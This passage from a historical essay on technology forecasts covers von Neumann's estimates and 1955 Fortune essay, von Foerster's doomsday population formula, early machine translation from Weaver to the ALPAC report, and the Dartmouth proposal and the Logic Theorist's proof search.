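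1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.69 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

By his 1948 figures, computers were far from this limit, so physics left a great deal of room for better machines. ENIAC's 20,000 tubes shared 150 kilowatts, or 7.5 watts each. At a million switchings a second, each switching used 7.5 millionths of a joule, about 2.6 million billion times the minimum. A nerve cell using a billionth of a tube's power and responding 200 times a second still uses about 13 billion times the minimum. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that the minimum applies to erasing information, so a machine that never erased anything could in principle use less energy.

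### The memory of the brain

Yale University invited von Neumann to give its Silliman lectures in 1956. MacTutor's *Von Neumann Silliman lectures* reproduces his widow Klara's recollection that he accepted on condition that they took only one week, because he had just joined the Atomic Energy Commission. According to the reference site History of Information, he had prepared the lectures by March 1956 but was too ill to travel. He was still working on the manuscript when he died in February 1957, and it appeared the next year as *The Computer and the Brain*.

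In the book, von Neumann estimated the brain's memory from how much it takes in. He assumed 10¹⁰ nerve cells, each receiving about 14 bits a second, over a life of 60 years, or about 2 × 10⁹ seconds:

10¹⁰ × 14 × 2 × 10⁹ = 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits

Von Neumann's estimate of the brain's memory capacity is about 35 billion gigabytes, 280,000 times the highest estimate Turing quoted in 1950. He assumed that the brain never really forgets anything. He also treated every nerve cell as a sense organ receiving its own information from outside. Most nerve cells receive signals from other nerve cells, however, so much of what they carry must be repetition. His total equals 28 billion bits for every nerve cell. He admitted that nobody knew where or how the brain stores memories, so his figure is better read as an upper limit on what a person could remember.

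The book also contains a forecast with a date, which is rare in his technical work. The best switches of the mid-1950s took about a millionth of a second for each logical step, and he expected this to fall to between one and ten billionths of a second within a decade. He was right, as circuits in the fastest computers of the mid-1960s switched in a few billionths of a second.

### Machines that build machines

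A machine that builds another machine needs tools and a set of instructions, so it seems that it must be more complicated than its product. Von Neumann thought this was true of simple machines, but that above some threshold of complexity a machine could build others as complex as itself, or more so. His argument, in the later part of the 1948 paper, uses an imaginary machine floating among a supply of standard parts. It has three components:

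1. A builds any machine whose description it receives.
2. B copies any description.
3. C controls the other two. It has A build the machine and B copy the description, then puts the copy inside the new machine.

The three together form D, which is given a description of itself. A builds a second D, B copies the description, and C inserts the copy into the second D. The result is identical to the original and can repeat the process.

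A complete description of a self-reproducing machine would seem to need a description of the description, then a description of that, and so on forever. Von Neumann avoided this by having the machine use the same description twice, first as instructions to follow and then as an object to copy, so the description never has to include a description of itself.

To get a more complicated product, someone gives D a description of a machine made up of D and an extra device, F. A can build that machine as easily as any other. The new machine contains everything in the old one plus F, and it can reproduce itself with F included.

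In the same talk, von Neumann compared genes to self-reproducing automata, according to History of Information's *John von Neumann Compares the Functions of Genes to Self-Reproducing Automata*. Cells likewise use genes in two ways, following them as instructions and copying them for the next generation. He gave the talk nearly five years before James Watson and Francis Crick published the structure of DNA. Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory* (1958) that the theory occupied von Neumann for much of the rest of his life.

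The argument shows that no law of logic prevents a machine from making something more complicated than itself. It does not locate the threshold, and von Neumann had no exact measure of complexity with which to do so. It also leaves open who designs F. In his example someone supplies the design. He noted that random changes to the description could also produce new varieties, as mutations do, but that most would not work. Programs that copy themselves have been common since the 1980s, but they depend on computers that people make. Nobody has built a machine that can make a complete copy of itself from raw materials.

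### The size of the earth

In 1955 *Fortune* asked a group of prominent Americans to imagine the next 25 years. The group included Chief Justice Earl Warren and the union leader George Meany (Ellenberg, 2025, *Americans to Celebrate*). Von Neumann's contribution, *Can We Survive Technology?*, appeared in June and was much gloomier than the assignment suggests. He thought a crisis had been developing since the 1940s and would probably go "far beyond all earlier patterns" by 1980.

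Von Neumann observed that faster technology had mostly not shortened the time large undertakings took. People's habits and reaction times set the pace, so they used the extra speed to operate over larger areas in the same time. Suppose a government can wait one day for a message to reach its border. If messages travel 80 kilometres a day, it can manage everything within 80 kilometres. If they travel 800, it can manage a hundred times the area. Once they travel 20,000 kilometres a day, they can reach any point on earth, and more speed adds no more territory.

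Von Neumann thought expansion had worked as a safety mechanism for about 150 years, because industrial countries could absorb technological tensions by spreading out and forming larger political units. He thought they had run out of room, so any further acceleration would have to shorten the time for decisions instead.

Most of his evidence was military. He wrote that by 1940 even the larger countries of western Europe were too small to survive a major defeat, and that only Russia could survive one. Nuclear weapons could now decide a war in less time than anyone would need to devise a defence. He predicted that nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900.

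Parts of this hold up well. A ballistic missile travels between continents in about half an hour, and a faster one would only reduce the warning time. The claim about political units fits less well. The United Nations had 60 members when the essay appeared and 154 in 1980, mostly because colonies became independent, so the number of separate governments rose while communications improved. Companies, markets and military alliances did grow larger, but von Neumann included political units in the same list.

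Von Neumann declined to say whether there would be a war before 1980. He doubted that fear of destruction would prevent one, since people had thought war too destructive before and had fought anyway. *Co-Existence, Neutralism, Third Force*, an article in the American political magazine *Dissent*, used this passage against the argument that the threat of mutual annihilation had made the case against war practical, and not only ethical or idealistic. The United States and the Soviet Union did not go to war with each other, but this cannot show whether deterrence was reliable or they were lucky.

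Von Neumann had already made one mistaken forecast about war. In the memoir *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958), a mathematician who had been his friend for 25 years, reports that most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War were remarkably accurate. But after it ended, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely almost at once. Ulam suspected that he took too rational a view of the causes of events, perhaps because of his work on game theory, the mathematics of strategy.

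### Energy, automation and climate control

The essay's most optimistic forecast was about energy. Von Neumann thought nuclear reactors were close to competing with coal and oil in the United States and would improve greatly with a decade of industrial effort. He also expected engineers to stop using reactors merely to boil water, and perhaps to move from fission to more abundant sources. He thought that within a few decades energy might cost nothing, like "the unmetered air", and that chemical makers would become the main users of coal and oil.

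In 1980 nuclear power supplied about 11 per cent of American electricity, and customers paid for it. Nearly all commercial reactors still make steam to turn a generator, and no fusion plant sells electricity. Even free fuel would not have made power free, because the reactor, staff and power lines would still cost money. Brookings' *Technology's dominant role in our "Fabulous Future"* lists free energy and atomic-powered transport among the *Fortune* collection's failed predictions, and says that almost all the contributors were wrong in both detail and broad conception.

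Von Neumann's forecast about automation was more accurate than his forecast about energy. Some machines already contained 10,000 tubes and 100,000 magnetic memory cores and made only a few errors a day or week. He had "no doubt" that people would use such machines to control industrial processes and to plan logistics and economic activity. Texaco put part of a Texas refinery under computer control in 1959, and by 1980 computers were common in factories and airlines. This forecast was easier to make than the one about energy, since it extended existing uses and gave no quantities. It left out the consequences for employment, which had worried Wiener most, and did not suggest that machines would think.

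Of his forecasts, von Neumann took climate control most seriously as a danger. The climate depends on how much sunlight the earth keeps, and he thought fairly small interventions could change that amount. Dust from Krakatoa's 1883 eruption stayed in the upper air for about three years. He calculated that if it had stayed for fifteen, or if five such eruptions had followed one another, the world might have cooled by six degrees Fahrenheit. The last ice age was only fifteen degrees colder than the present. Spreading a thin coloured layer over ice would warm the earth, because the ice would reflect less sunlight and melt. He estimated that this would cost about as much as building a railway system.

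Von Neumann expected large-scale intervention in the weather within a few decades. He wrote that the main difficulty was predicting the results in detail. His weakest assumption was that science was rapidly approaching the knowledge needed to do this. In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed that in a simple model of the atmosphere, tiny differences in starting conditions grow until two forecasts have nothing in common. The American government spent two decades trying to weaken hurricanes by seeding their clouds and gave up in 1983 without a clear success.

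Von Neumann also predicted that once such methods existed, people would exploit them. The United States seeded clouds over Vietnam and Laos from 1967 to 1972 to flood enemy supply routes. The largest change to the climate, however, was unplanned and came from burning coal and oil. He had mentioned in passing that the carbon dioxide this released might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. The total warming since the nineteenth century is now more than two degrees.

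### Why he rejected bans

Von Neumann called the prohibition of dangerous technologies a "pseudosolution", and gave several reasons:

- The branches of technology and science are so intertwined that only an end to all technical progress would work in the long run.
- Useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate. People who had tried to keep military science apart from open science had succeeded for perhaps five years at a time.
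- A country that broke the ban could gain a military advantage, so someone would have to enforce it everywhere. Any authority strong enough to do that could exist only if the world had already settled its conflicts.
- Prohibition went against "the whole ethos of the industrial age", and people would accept it only after the disasters it was supposed to prevent.

The third reason is the strongest. The Soviet Union, for example, signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly ran a very large programme to make them. But the argument is too pessimistic about partial bans. The Americans, Soviets and British stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere in 1963, when each could have detected a violation by the others. A 1977 treaty banned the use of weather modification in war. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer,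 and industry found substitutes without abandoning the rest of chemistry.

In each of these cases, cheating was easy to detect, a substitute was available, or the technique was not worth much. Von Neumann did not consider such conditions, but his larger point still stands because none of these cases removed the general danger he described. He thought that danger came from technological power as such, and that banning one invention would leave the rest of it in place.

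He would have preferred to abolish war but did not count on it, and relied instead on "a long sequence of small, correct decisions". He thought people had a natural ability to come through such dangers "after varying amounts of trouble", and asked only for patience, flexibility and intelligence. He also warned that most first guesses about how technology will change society turn out to be wrong, as his own predictions about energy largely did.

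### Ulam's sentence about a singularity

Later writers on accelerating technology most often cite von Neumann for a remark that comes from a single sentence in Ulam's memoir, not from anything von Neumann published. Ulam recalls a conversation about how "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and changes in how people live seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

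Ulam sent a first draft of this to Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Institute for Advanced Study, on 30 December 1957, nearly eleven months after von Neumann's death. In their letters, held in the Institute's archives (Oppenheimer and Ulam, 1958), Ulam said he had written the draft in haste and asked what to add or leave out. Oppenheimer replied on 9 January that he would not change a word. The draft already contained the singularity sentence exactly as Ulam later published it.

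Ulam gave no date for the conversation, and he and von Neumann were friends for a quarter of a century. He did not put the sentence in quotation marks, although he quoted von Neumann directly in the one before it. He wrote only that the conversation "centered on" the subject, so it is uncertain which of them used the word "singularity". The sentence doesn't mention computers or machine intelligence. The preceding sentence is about whether people will go on valuing science, since "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future".

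The *Fortune* essay is better evidence of what von Neumann thought, because he wrote it himself. It also describes accelerating technology and a crisis whose outcome "nobody can say". But in the essay the crisis comes from the limited size of the earth, and he expected people to survive.

In mathematics, "essential singularity" has an exact meaning that does not fit runaway growth very well. If a function simply grows to infinity near a point, as 1/x does near zero, mathematicians call the point a pole. Near an essential singularity, a function behaves much more wildly and comes as close as you like to every possible value. If Ulam or von Neumann meant the term strictly, it suggests a future that nobody can predict, whether or not anything becomes infinite. They may well have been using it loosely in conversation.

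### Growth that becomes infinite

Fast growth alone does not produce a singularity. In *Defense in Atomic War*, a talk from about 1955, von Neumann estimated that the overall capacity of computers had nearly doubled every year since 1945. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, and he knew of one case where the increase since 1946 had been three or four thousandfold. This is exponential growth, in which a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to its size:

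dx/dt = rx, which gives x = x₀eʳᵗ

Here x₀ is the starting amount, r is the constant growth rate and t is time. The result is finite for every value of t. A quantity that doubles every year grows by a factor of about 10³⁰ in a century, but in the following year it still only doubles.

The result changes if the growth rate rises with the quantity itself. Suppose that growth is proportional to the square of x:

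dx/dt = kx²

Dividing both sides by x² gives (1/x²)(dx/dt) = k. The left side is the rate at which 1/x falls, so 1/x goes down by the same amount, k, every year:

1/x = 1/x₀ − kt

x = x₀ / (1 − kx₀t)

When t reaches 1/(kx₀), the denominator is zero and x is infinite. In this kind of growth, called hyperbolic, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the next take 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. Henry Adams wanted his shrinking phases of history to end in the same way, but he made the length of each phase in years the square root of the one before, so no phase is ever shorter than a year.

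Any constant power above 1, not only 2, gives infinity at a finite date, though a power only slightly above 1 may put that date very far off. Predicting a singularity of this kind therefore requires evidence that the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows and a reason to think it will keep rising, but von Neumann's estimate of one doubling a year provides neither.

### Von Foerster's population formula

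World population appeared to meet the first requirement. In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, at the University of Illinois, published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday*. They fitted a curve to estimates of the number of people alive over about two thousand years:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)⁰·⁹⁹

N is the population and t is the year. The formula divides by zero at t = 2026.87, which is Friday 13 November 2026, von Foerster's 115th birthday. The choice of day was a joke, since the fit had a margin of about five and a half years either way, but the paper's reasoning was serious. The formula implies that population grows at a rate proportional to N^(1 + 1/0.99), or about N^2.01, which is almost exactly the square law.

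The paper also suggested why a larger population might grow faster. Animals that compete for a fixed supply of food multiply more slowly as they become more numerous, but people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at overcoming its natural limits. This resembles Ogburn's argument about the stock of inventions, with people in place of inventions. The paper concluded that our descendants would be squeezed to death rather than starve, and called for population control.

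The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates for the middle of each year:

| Year | Formula (billions) | Estimated population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 479 | 8.3 |

For thirty years, until the early 1990s, the world had more people than the formula predicted, so anyone who checked only the totals would have expected doomsday sooner than forecast.

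The real growth rate fell below the formula's rate in about 1975, nearly twenty years before the real total fell below the formula's total. Under the formula, the annual percentage growth is 99 divided by the number of years left, so it keeps rising. It should have been about 1.6 per cent in the mid-1960s and 3.8 per cent in 2000. The real rate peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s, then fell to about 1.3 per cent in 2000 and less than 1 per cent today.

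Better technology did help keep more people alive, as the authors expected. But the growth rate could keep rising as their formula predicted only if families kept having enough children, and as people became richer and more of their children survived, they chose to have fewer. Even without that choice, biology would have stopped the curve before it reached infinity, because from about May 2025 the formula requires the population to double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy.

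## Machine translation promised in three to five years, 1949 to 1966

Translation was the first intellectual job for which researchers set a date for automation, governments funded the work, and an official committee then reviewed the results. Turing and von Neumann had not asked anyone to fund their forecasts.

### Weaver and the code

In March 1947 Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, wrote to ask Wiener whether a computer could translate. He said that when he looked at an article in Russian, he told himself it was "really written in English, but it has been coded in some strange symbols". Wiener replied that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague for a mechanical scheme to offer much hope. Weaver (1949) quoted both letters in *Translation*, a memorandum he sent to about two hundred acquaintances.

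Weaver supported the comparison with codes with a story from the war. A mathematician had enciphered a Turkish message of about 100 words, and a colleague who knew no Turkish recovered it by the next day. The colleague thought he had failed, because the result meant nothing to him. Weaver concluded that patterns of letters must have something in common across languages. But the colleague had only recovered the Turkish text and had not translated it. Deciphering reverses a rule that somebody applied to a text, and nobody writes a Russian article by applying such a rule to an English one.

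Weaver's suggestion about context was more useful. A reader who sees only the word "fast" cannot tell whether it means "rapid" or "motionless". The meaning becomes clear if the reader can also see N words on either side, for a large enough N. Weaver wanted researchers to find the smallest N that would work often enough in each kind of writing. He saw that no dictionary could list every phrase. With a vocabulary of 2,000 words and N equal to 5, there are 2,000¹¹, or about 2 × 10³⁶, possible strings of eleven words.

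He gave no date. He thought "perfect" translation was almost surely unattainable, and he expected a process with a known percentage of errors.

### The demonstration of January 1954

In June 1952, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, organised the first conference on machine translation. He recalled in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) that he was probably the only person in the world at the time who spent more than half his time on the subject. Léon Dostert, who had set up the simultaneous interpreting at the Nuremberg trials and by then ran Georgetown University's language institute, came to the conference sceptical and left wanting to try an experiment. He persuaded his friend Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, to collaborate.

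On 7 January 1954 they showed the result to reporters and officials in New York. An operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences, spelled in Roman letters, onto cards. An IBM 701 computer printed an English version of each in six or seven seconds. According to IBM's press release, *701 Translator* (1954), the machine translated more than sixty sentences using six rules and a vocabulary of 250 words.

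The linguist Paul Garvin wrote the rules as he chose the sentences. Most of the sentences were about organic chemistry and repeated a few patterns, such as "They prepare TNT" and "TNT is prepared out of coal". Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, counts about twenty others on general subjects. There were no negative sentences, questions or sentences with a second clause, and nearly all the verbs were in the third person.

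The 250 "words" included stems and endings, which the dictionary stored separately. Each entry had at most two English equivalents and up to three code numbers. The codes told the program which rule to apply and what to look for in the neighbouring entries. This is how it processed *vyelyichyina ugla opryedyelyayetsya otnoshyenyiyem dlyini dugi k radyiusu*:

| Entry | English choices | What the program checked | Result |
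|---|---|---|---|
| vyelyichyina | magnitude | Nothing | magnitude |
| ugl- | coal / angle | Next entry has code 222, so take the second choice | angle |
| -a | of / nothing | Previous entry lacks code 23, so take the first choice and reverse the order | of angle |
| opryedyelyayetsya | is determined | Nothing | is determined |
| otnoshyenyi- | relation / the relation | Next word has code 25, so take the second choice | the relation |
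| -yem | by / nothing | No code 23, so reverse | by the relation |
| dlyin- and -i | length; of / nothing | No code 23, so reverse | of length |
| dug- and -i | arc; of / nothing | No code 23, so reverse | of arc |
| k | to / for | Next entry has code 221, so take the first choice | to |
| radyius- and -u | radius; to / nothing | *k* has code 23, so the ending adds nothing | radius |

The output was "Magnitude of angle is determined by the relation of length of arc to radius".

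The code for choosing between "angle" and "coal" uses a real feature of Russian, since the two words take different endings. Other codes were much more arbitrary. The program had no categories such as noun and verb, and it could look only at adjacent words. Hutchins thinks that Garvin could have added more chemistry sentences with the same patterns by enlarging the dictionary, but that he had designed the entries for the general sentences just for the occasion. Reporters mostly quoted the general sentences, which were the weakest evidence that the method would work on anything else.

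### Dostert's forecast

Dostert told the audience that "five, perhaps three years hence", electronic translation "in important functional areas of several languages may well be an accomplished fact". That put the date between January 1957 and January 1959. He expected to start with a separate dictionary for each technical field, where words have fewer meanings, and to reach everyday language later. He did not promise that a machine would translate whole books at once.

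The forecast has a date and a limited subject but no standard of quality, and only the words "may well" indicate confidence. Hutchins reports in *The first public demonstration of machine translation* that Dostert also estimated the work involved with the forecast, expecting 100 rules to be enough for 20,000 words. Each rule in the demonstration had served about 42 dictionary entries, so he was assuming that the average rule would cover nearly five times as many.

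Cuthbert Hurd of IBM expected a computer designed for translation in three to five years (Plumb 1954, *New York Times*). Dostert told the *New York Herald Tribune* that machines able to read printed text might also take three to five years (Ubell 1954). A decade later the US Air Force was still typing in its Russian texts, though this was a minor part of the cost.

Georgetown had no official grant until June 1956, when the National Science Foundation passed on funds from the Central Intelligence Agency, apparently because the Soviet Union had started similar research. More than twenty people joined the project, and within months they gave up the coding method of 1954. Because the money came late, Dostert's five years could fairly be counted from the grant, but they would still have ended in June 1961. When Georgetown tried to produce useful translations in 1962, people had to correct the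 output, which took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary translation.

### "The box was in the pen"

Bar-Hillel toured nearly all the American research centres in late 1958, just before Dostert's deadline. He estimated that the world was then spending three million dollars a year on machine translation, up from about ten thousand in 1952. He concluded that researchers had solved many problems, but only the easiest. He criticised the goal of "fully automatic high quality translation", meaning work as good as a qualified translator's with nobody correcting it.

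Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, based his argument on a short story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen. John was very happy." If "pen" can mean only a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, every reader chooses the enclosure. The story doesn't give any sizes, but readers know that a toy box is too big for a writing pen and small enough for a playpen.

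Bar-Hillel used this against Weaver. He argued that enough context settles a word's meaning for an intelligent reader because the reader already knows a great deal about the world. A computer could have the whole book in its memory and still lack that knowledge. Colleagues asked why nobody could give it to the machine. He answered that this would require a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical", since the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Anyone who knows that a room contains eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and in 1960 nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

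He did not know how often such sentences occurred, and he admitted that a whole scientific article might contain none. Even occasional sentences of this kind were enough to support his conclusion, because a translation service could not know in advance which articles contained them and would have to employ someone to check every article.

He also warned against mistaking early progress for most of the job. Suppose a twenty-word Russian sentence has 30,000 possible English versions because its words can have several meanings, and a program settles all but four words, each with three meanings left. That leaves 3⁴, or 81, versions. On the logarithmic scale Turing used for storage, the uncertainty has fallen from about 14.9 bits to 6.3, so more than 40 per cent of it remains, although the drop from 30,000 versions to 81 looks like nearly complete success.

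Bar-Hillel sometimes ruled out fully automatic high quality translation for "the foreseeable future" and sometimes "not only in the near future but altogether". Bar-Hillel (1962) repeated that the quality of fully automatic translation "will never approach that of qualified human translators". He was more hopeful about translation shared between a machine and a human editor, and thought commercial centres for it could open within a few years.

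### The official review

In 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) at the request of the agencies funding the research. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired it. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as producing useful text without human editing, and concluded that nobody had yet achieved this for general scientific text or was likely to soon.

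The committee printed samples from four systems, all translating the same Russian article on space biology. One listed "onion/bow" among the plants, because a single Russian word means both. Another turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets", and a third rendered cells of different tissues as "cages of different fabrics". These mistakes are more basic than Bar-Hillel's example. A good biology dictionary of the kind Dostert proposed would have prevented most of them. They show how far behind the systems were, but not that a lack of knowledge about the world held them back.

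Tests on readers measured the damage. People who read raw machine output in physics were 10 per cent less accurate and 21 per cent slower than people who read human translations, and their comprehension was 29 per cent lower. Editing reduced the differences to 3, 11 and 13 per cent. The air force's edited machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $33 from outside contractors. The government's Joint Publications Research Service charged $16 per 1,000 English words. (An English translation usually has more words than the Russian original, so the real gap is a little smaller.)

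ALPAC also doubted that anyone needed the machines. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 in an average month. The committee estimated that the government had spent $20 million over ten years on machine translation and related subjects, more than it spent on translation itself in a year. In *ALPAC*, Hutchins (1996) argues that $12–13 million is more realistic for American research, because the committee's total included computer equipment and other projects.

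He also objects to ALPAC's comparison of sentences from the 1954 demonstration with the new samples, which the committee found harder to read. Garvin had built the 1954 program for those sentences, while the later systems had to translate an article nobody had prepared for them. The comparison is good evidence that the demonstration had misled people, which was the committee's main point, but it is no evidence that research had gone backwards.

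Some officials disputed ALPAC's verdict, arguing that machine translation was already going on in five facilities (Titus 1967). The two sides disagreed partly over the definition of machine translation, since the committee did not count output that people had to edit.

According to Hutchins (2014), the report virtually ended American research for more than a decade, though work continued in Canada, France and Germany. The report was not the only cause, as Georgetown had received no money since 1963 and three other university projects had also closed before it appeared. A project at the University of Texas lasted until 1975. ALPAC recommended supporting basic research on language and better aids for human translators. It cited a German trial in which translators with ordinary reference books took 66 per cent longer on average than those with a computer-made glossary of the technical terms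 in their text.

### Dostert's forecast after the deadline

How far off Dostert's forecast was depends on the quality of translation he had in mind. The American air force began using a system called Systran in 1970 to produce rough translations from Russian, eleven years after the later date he gave. From 1977 a Canadian program produced translations that needed little editing, but only of public weather forecasts from English into French. Free web services brought rough translation between many languages to the public in the late 1990s and 2000s. Dostert correctly expected technical subjects to come before everyday language, but his date was at least a decade too early on any reading of the forecast that includes several languages.

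Other methods eventually worked better than the rules he expected to multiply. Around 1990, researchers at IBM returned to Weaver's idea and treated a French sentence as if it were an English one garbled in transmission. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages, to estimate the most probable English original. Neural networks replaced this method in the 2010s, and translation is now one of many tasks that large language models perform.

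### Was Bar-Hillel right?

Bar-Hillel was right about what the task requires. A program might choose "playpen" in his first example because "toy" and "little" occur nearby, but nearby words are not enough in his second. "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words, and only the relative sizes of the objects show that "pen" means different things. A system that consistently gets both right must use information from outside the sentence, whatever form that information takes.

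He was wrong that machines could never have such information. Large language models can translate the story of John's toy box correctly, and nobody had to write them a universal encyclopedia. They pick up facts about boxes and pens by learning to predict words in very large amounts of text. The story is a poor test by itself, because it has been in print with its answer since 1960. Similar sentences are better evidence. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", the word "it" means the trophy, but if "big" becomes "small", it means the suitcase. A translator into French has to decide which is meant, because the French word for trophy is masculine and the word for suitcase is feminine. By 2019 a language model trained for the purpose answered about 90 per cent of a standard set of such questions correctly, though researchers suspected that accidental clues in the wording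 had helped it.

He was wrong to draw a conclusion about all possible programs from the lack of any workable proposal in 1960. That lack was a good reason to expect no success soon, and his argument held up very well as a forecast for the next few decades. But the lack of a proposal did not show that people would have to supply every fact one at a time. His own example of the chairs suggests otherwise, since a person can derive any number of facts from one.

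His full standard is harder to judge, because it requires the quality of a qualified translator across all kinds of text with nobody checking. Translating difficult sentences correctly does not show that a machine meets it. In 2024 the American health department required hospitals and insurers that receive federal money to have a qualified person review machine translations of critical documents. The rule reflects the harm a mistake could do and does not measure how often machines make one. Bar-Hillel also warned that smooth, grammatical output gives readers few signs that something is wrong, which makes checking difficult, and modern systems produce much smoother text than those of 1960.

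The partnership between machine and editor that he recommended is now ordinary practice and has had an international standard since 2017. The terms of this work matter to translators as much as the number of jobs. In ALPAC's small trial of editing machine output, eight translators found editing harder than translating, eight found it easier and six noticed no difference. Editing took them as long as translating from scratch, yet they said they would accept less pay per word for it.

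## Ten-year forecasts from the founders of artificial intelligence, 1955 to 1960

Georgetown's machine translation researchers received their first government grant in June 1956. That summer a small group met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire with the much wider aim of finding out how machines could do anything that calls for intelligence.

### One summer at Dartmouth

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester asked for ten people to spend two months on the subject. McCarthy taught mathematics at Dartmouth, Minsky was a research fellow at Harvard, and Rochester had helped design the IBM 701.

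"A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence" (1955) started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It proposed studying how machines could use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. It forecast only that a well-chosen group could make "a significant advance" on at least one of these problems in a summer, a standard that one good idea might have met.

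The Dartmouth proposers conceded that computers might be too slow and too small to simulate many of the brain's higher functions, but they thought the major obstacle was "our inability to write programs taking full advantage of what we have". Turing had reached a similar view by estimating the programming labour, and he had also estimated how much memory a conversing machine would need. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2013), in *AI prediction case study 1*, give the IBM 701's memory as 73,728 bits. It would have needed about 13,600 times as much to reach Turing's figure. The Dartmouth proposers gave no estimate of their own and relied on their expert judgement for their claim about capacity.

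Armstrong and colleagues think this judgement was reasonable at the time. The four men had often reduced complicated problems to simple models, then turned those into useful theories or working machines. Computers were already doing mathematics that took people years of training, so there was little reason to suspect that understanding English would be much harder. But the early successes might have come from the easiest problems, as Bar-Hillel later concluded about translation. A commenter on the article compares the proposal to a project estimate, because it specifies the work, the staff and the schedule. People who write such estimates often fit the work to the money and time available.

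The participants came for different lengths of time and never agreed on a joint research plan. Newell and Simon brought the most advanced program, but they had written it before they arrived.

### How the Logic Theorist searched for a proof

Newell and Simon wrote their program, the Logic Theorist, with J. C. Shaw, a programmer at RAND. They first tested it without a computer. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that Simon's wife, his children and several graduate students each acted as one part of the program. De Prony had organised his human calculators in much the same way, and Simon was delighted when Gigerenzer and Goldstein pointed this out to him decades later.

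The program looked for proofs of theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) compared the task's difficulty to that of high-school geometry in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*. Every line of a proof must be an axiom, a theorem already proved, or a statement that follows from these by the rules of logic. The rules don't determine which legal steps are useful, so a program that tried legal steps at random would almost always run out of time or memory.

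The Logic Theorist therefore used heuristics, rules of thumb that shorten a search without guaranteeing a solution. Its main heuristic was to work backwards from the statement it had to prove. Suppose the statement is "p implies p", and the program already has "(p or p) implies p" and "p implies (p or p)" in memory. It tries its methods in a fixed order:

1. **Substitution:** It looks for a stored theorem that would become "p implies p" if it replaced one variable with something else. It finds none.
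2. **Detachment:** It looks for a theorem of the form "A implies (p implies p)", because proving A would then be enough. It finds one in which A is simply p. But p stands for any statement, true or false, so nobody can prove it.
3. **Chaining:** It already has "p implies (p or p)". If it could also show that "(p or p) implies p", the two would join to give "p implies p". It finds that this second statement is an axiom, and the proof is complete.

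Other heuristics reduced the work within each method. Before trying a substitution, the program compared simple descriptions of the theorems and its target, such as how many different variables each contained, and tried only the theorems that resembled the target, about a tenth of the list. To turn "p implies (q or p)" into "r implies (r or r)", it matched the first letters of the two expressions to find that p must become r, instead of trying every possible replacement for p.

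The Logic Theorist ran on RAND's JOHNNIAC computer, which carried out about 15,000 operations a second. The program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, about half of them in less than a minute each. Newell and colleagues estimated that their main alternative, which searched every possibility, would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

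That comparison depends on how good the alternative is. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that used a systematic method designed for this kind of logic. It ran on a faster computer and proved more than 200 theorems from the same part of *Principia* in about three minutes of computing time. Simon later acknowledged that other programs were faster, but said he and Newell had wanted to study how people think.

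Their evidence that the program resembled people came from changing which theorems it had in memory. With all the earlier theorems available, it proved Theorem 2.12 in one step and about 10 seconds. With only the axioms it failed, but when they added one helpful theorem, it found a three-step proof in 15 minutes. Extra theorems could also slow it down. It proved Theorem 2.48 in 15 minutes with the axioms and one well-chosen theorem, but took 45 minutes with every earlier theorem in memory because it explored so many dead ends. Students also benefit from hints and get lost in irrelevant facts, though this doesn't show that the program searches the way they do.

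The running times were a bad sign for harder problems. Newell and colleagues reported that time rose sharply, "perhaps exponentially", with each extra step in a proof. In the case of Theorem 2.12, two extra steps multiplied the time by 90, or about 9.5 for each step. The two runs used different stored theorems, so the figure is very rough, but at that rate a ten-step proof would take

15 minutes × 9.5⁷ ≈ 200 years

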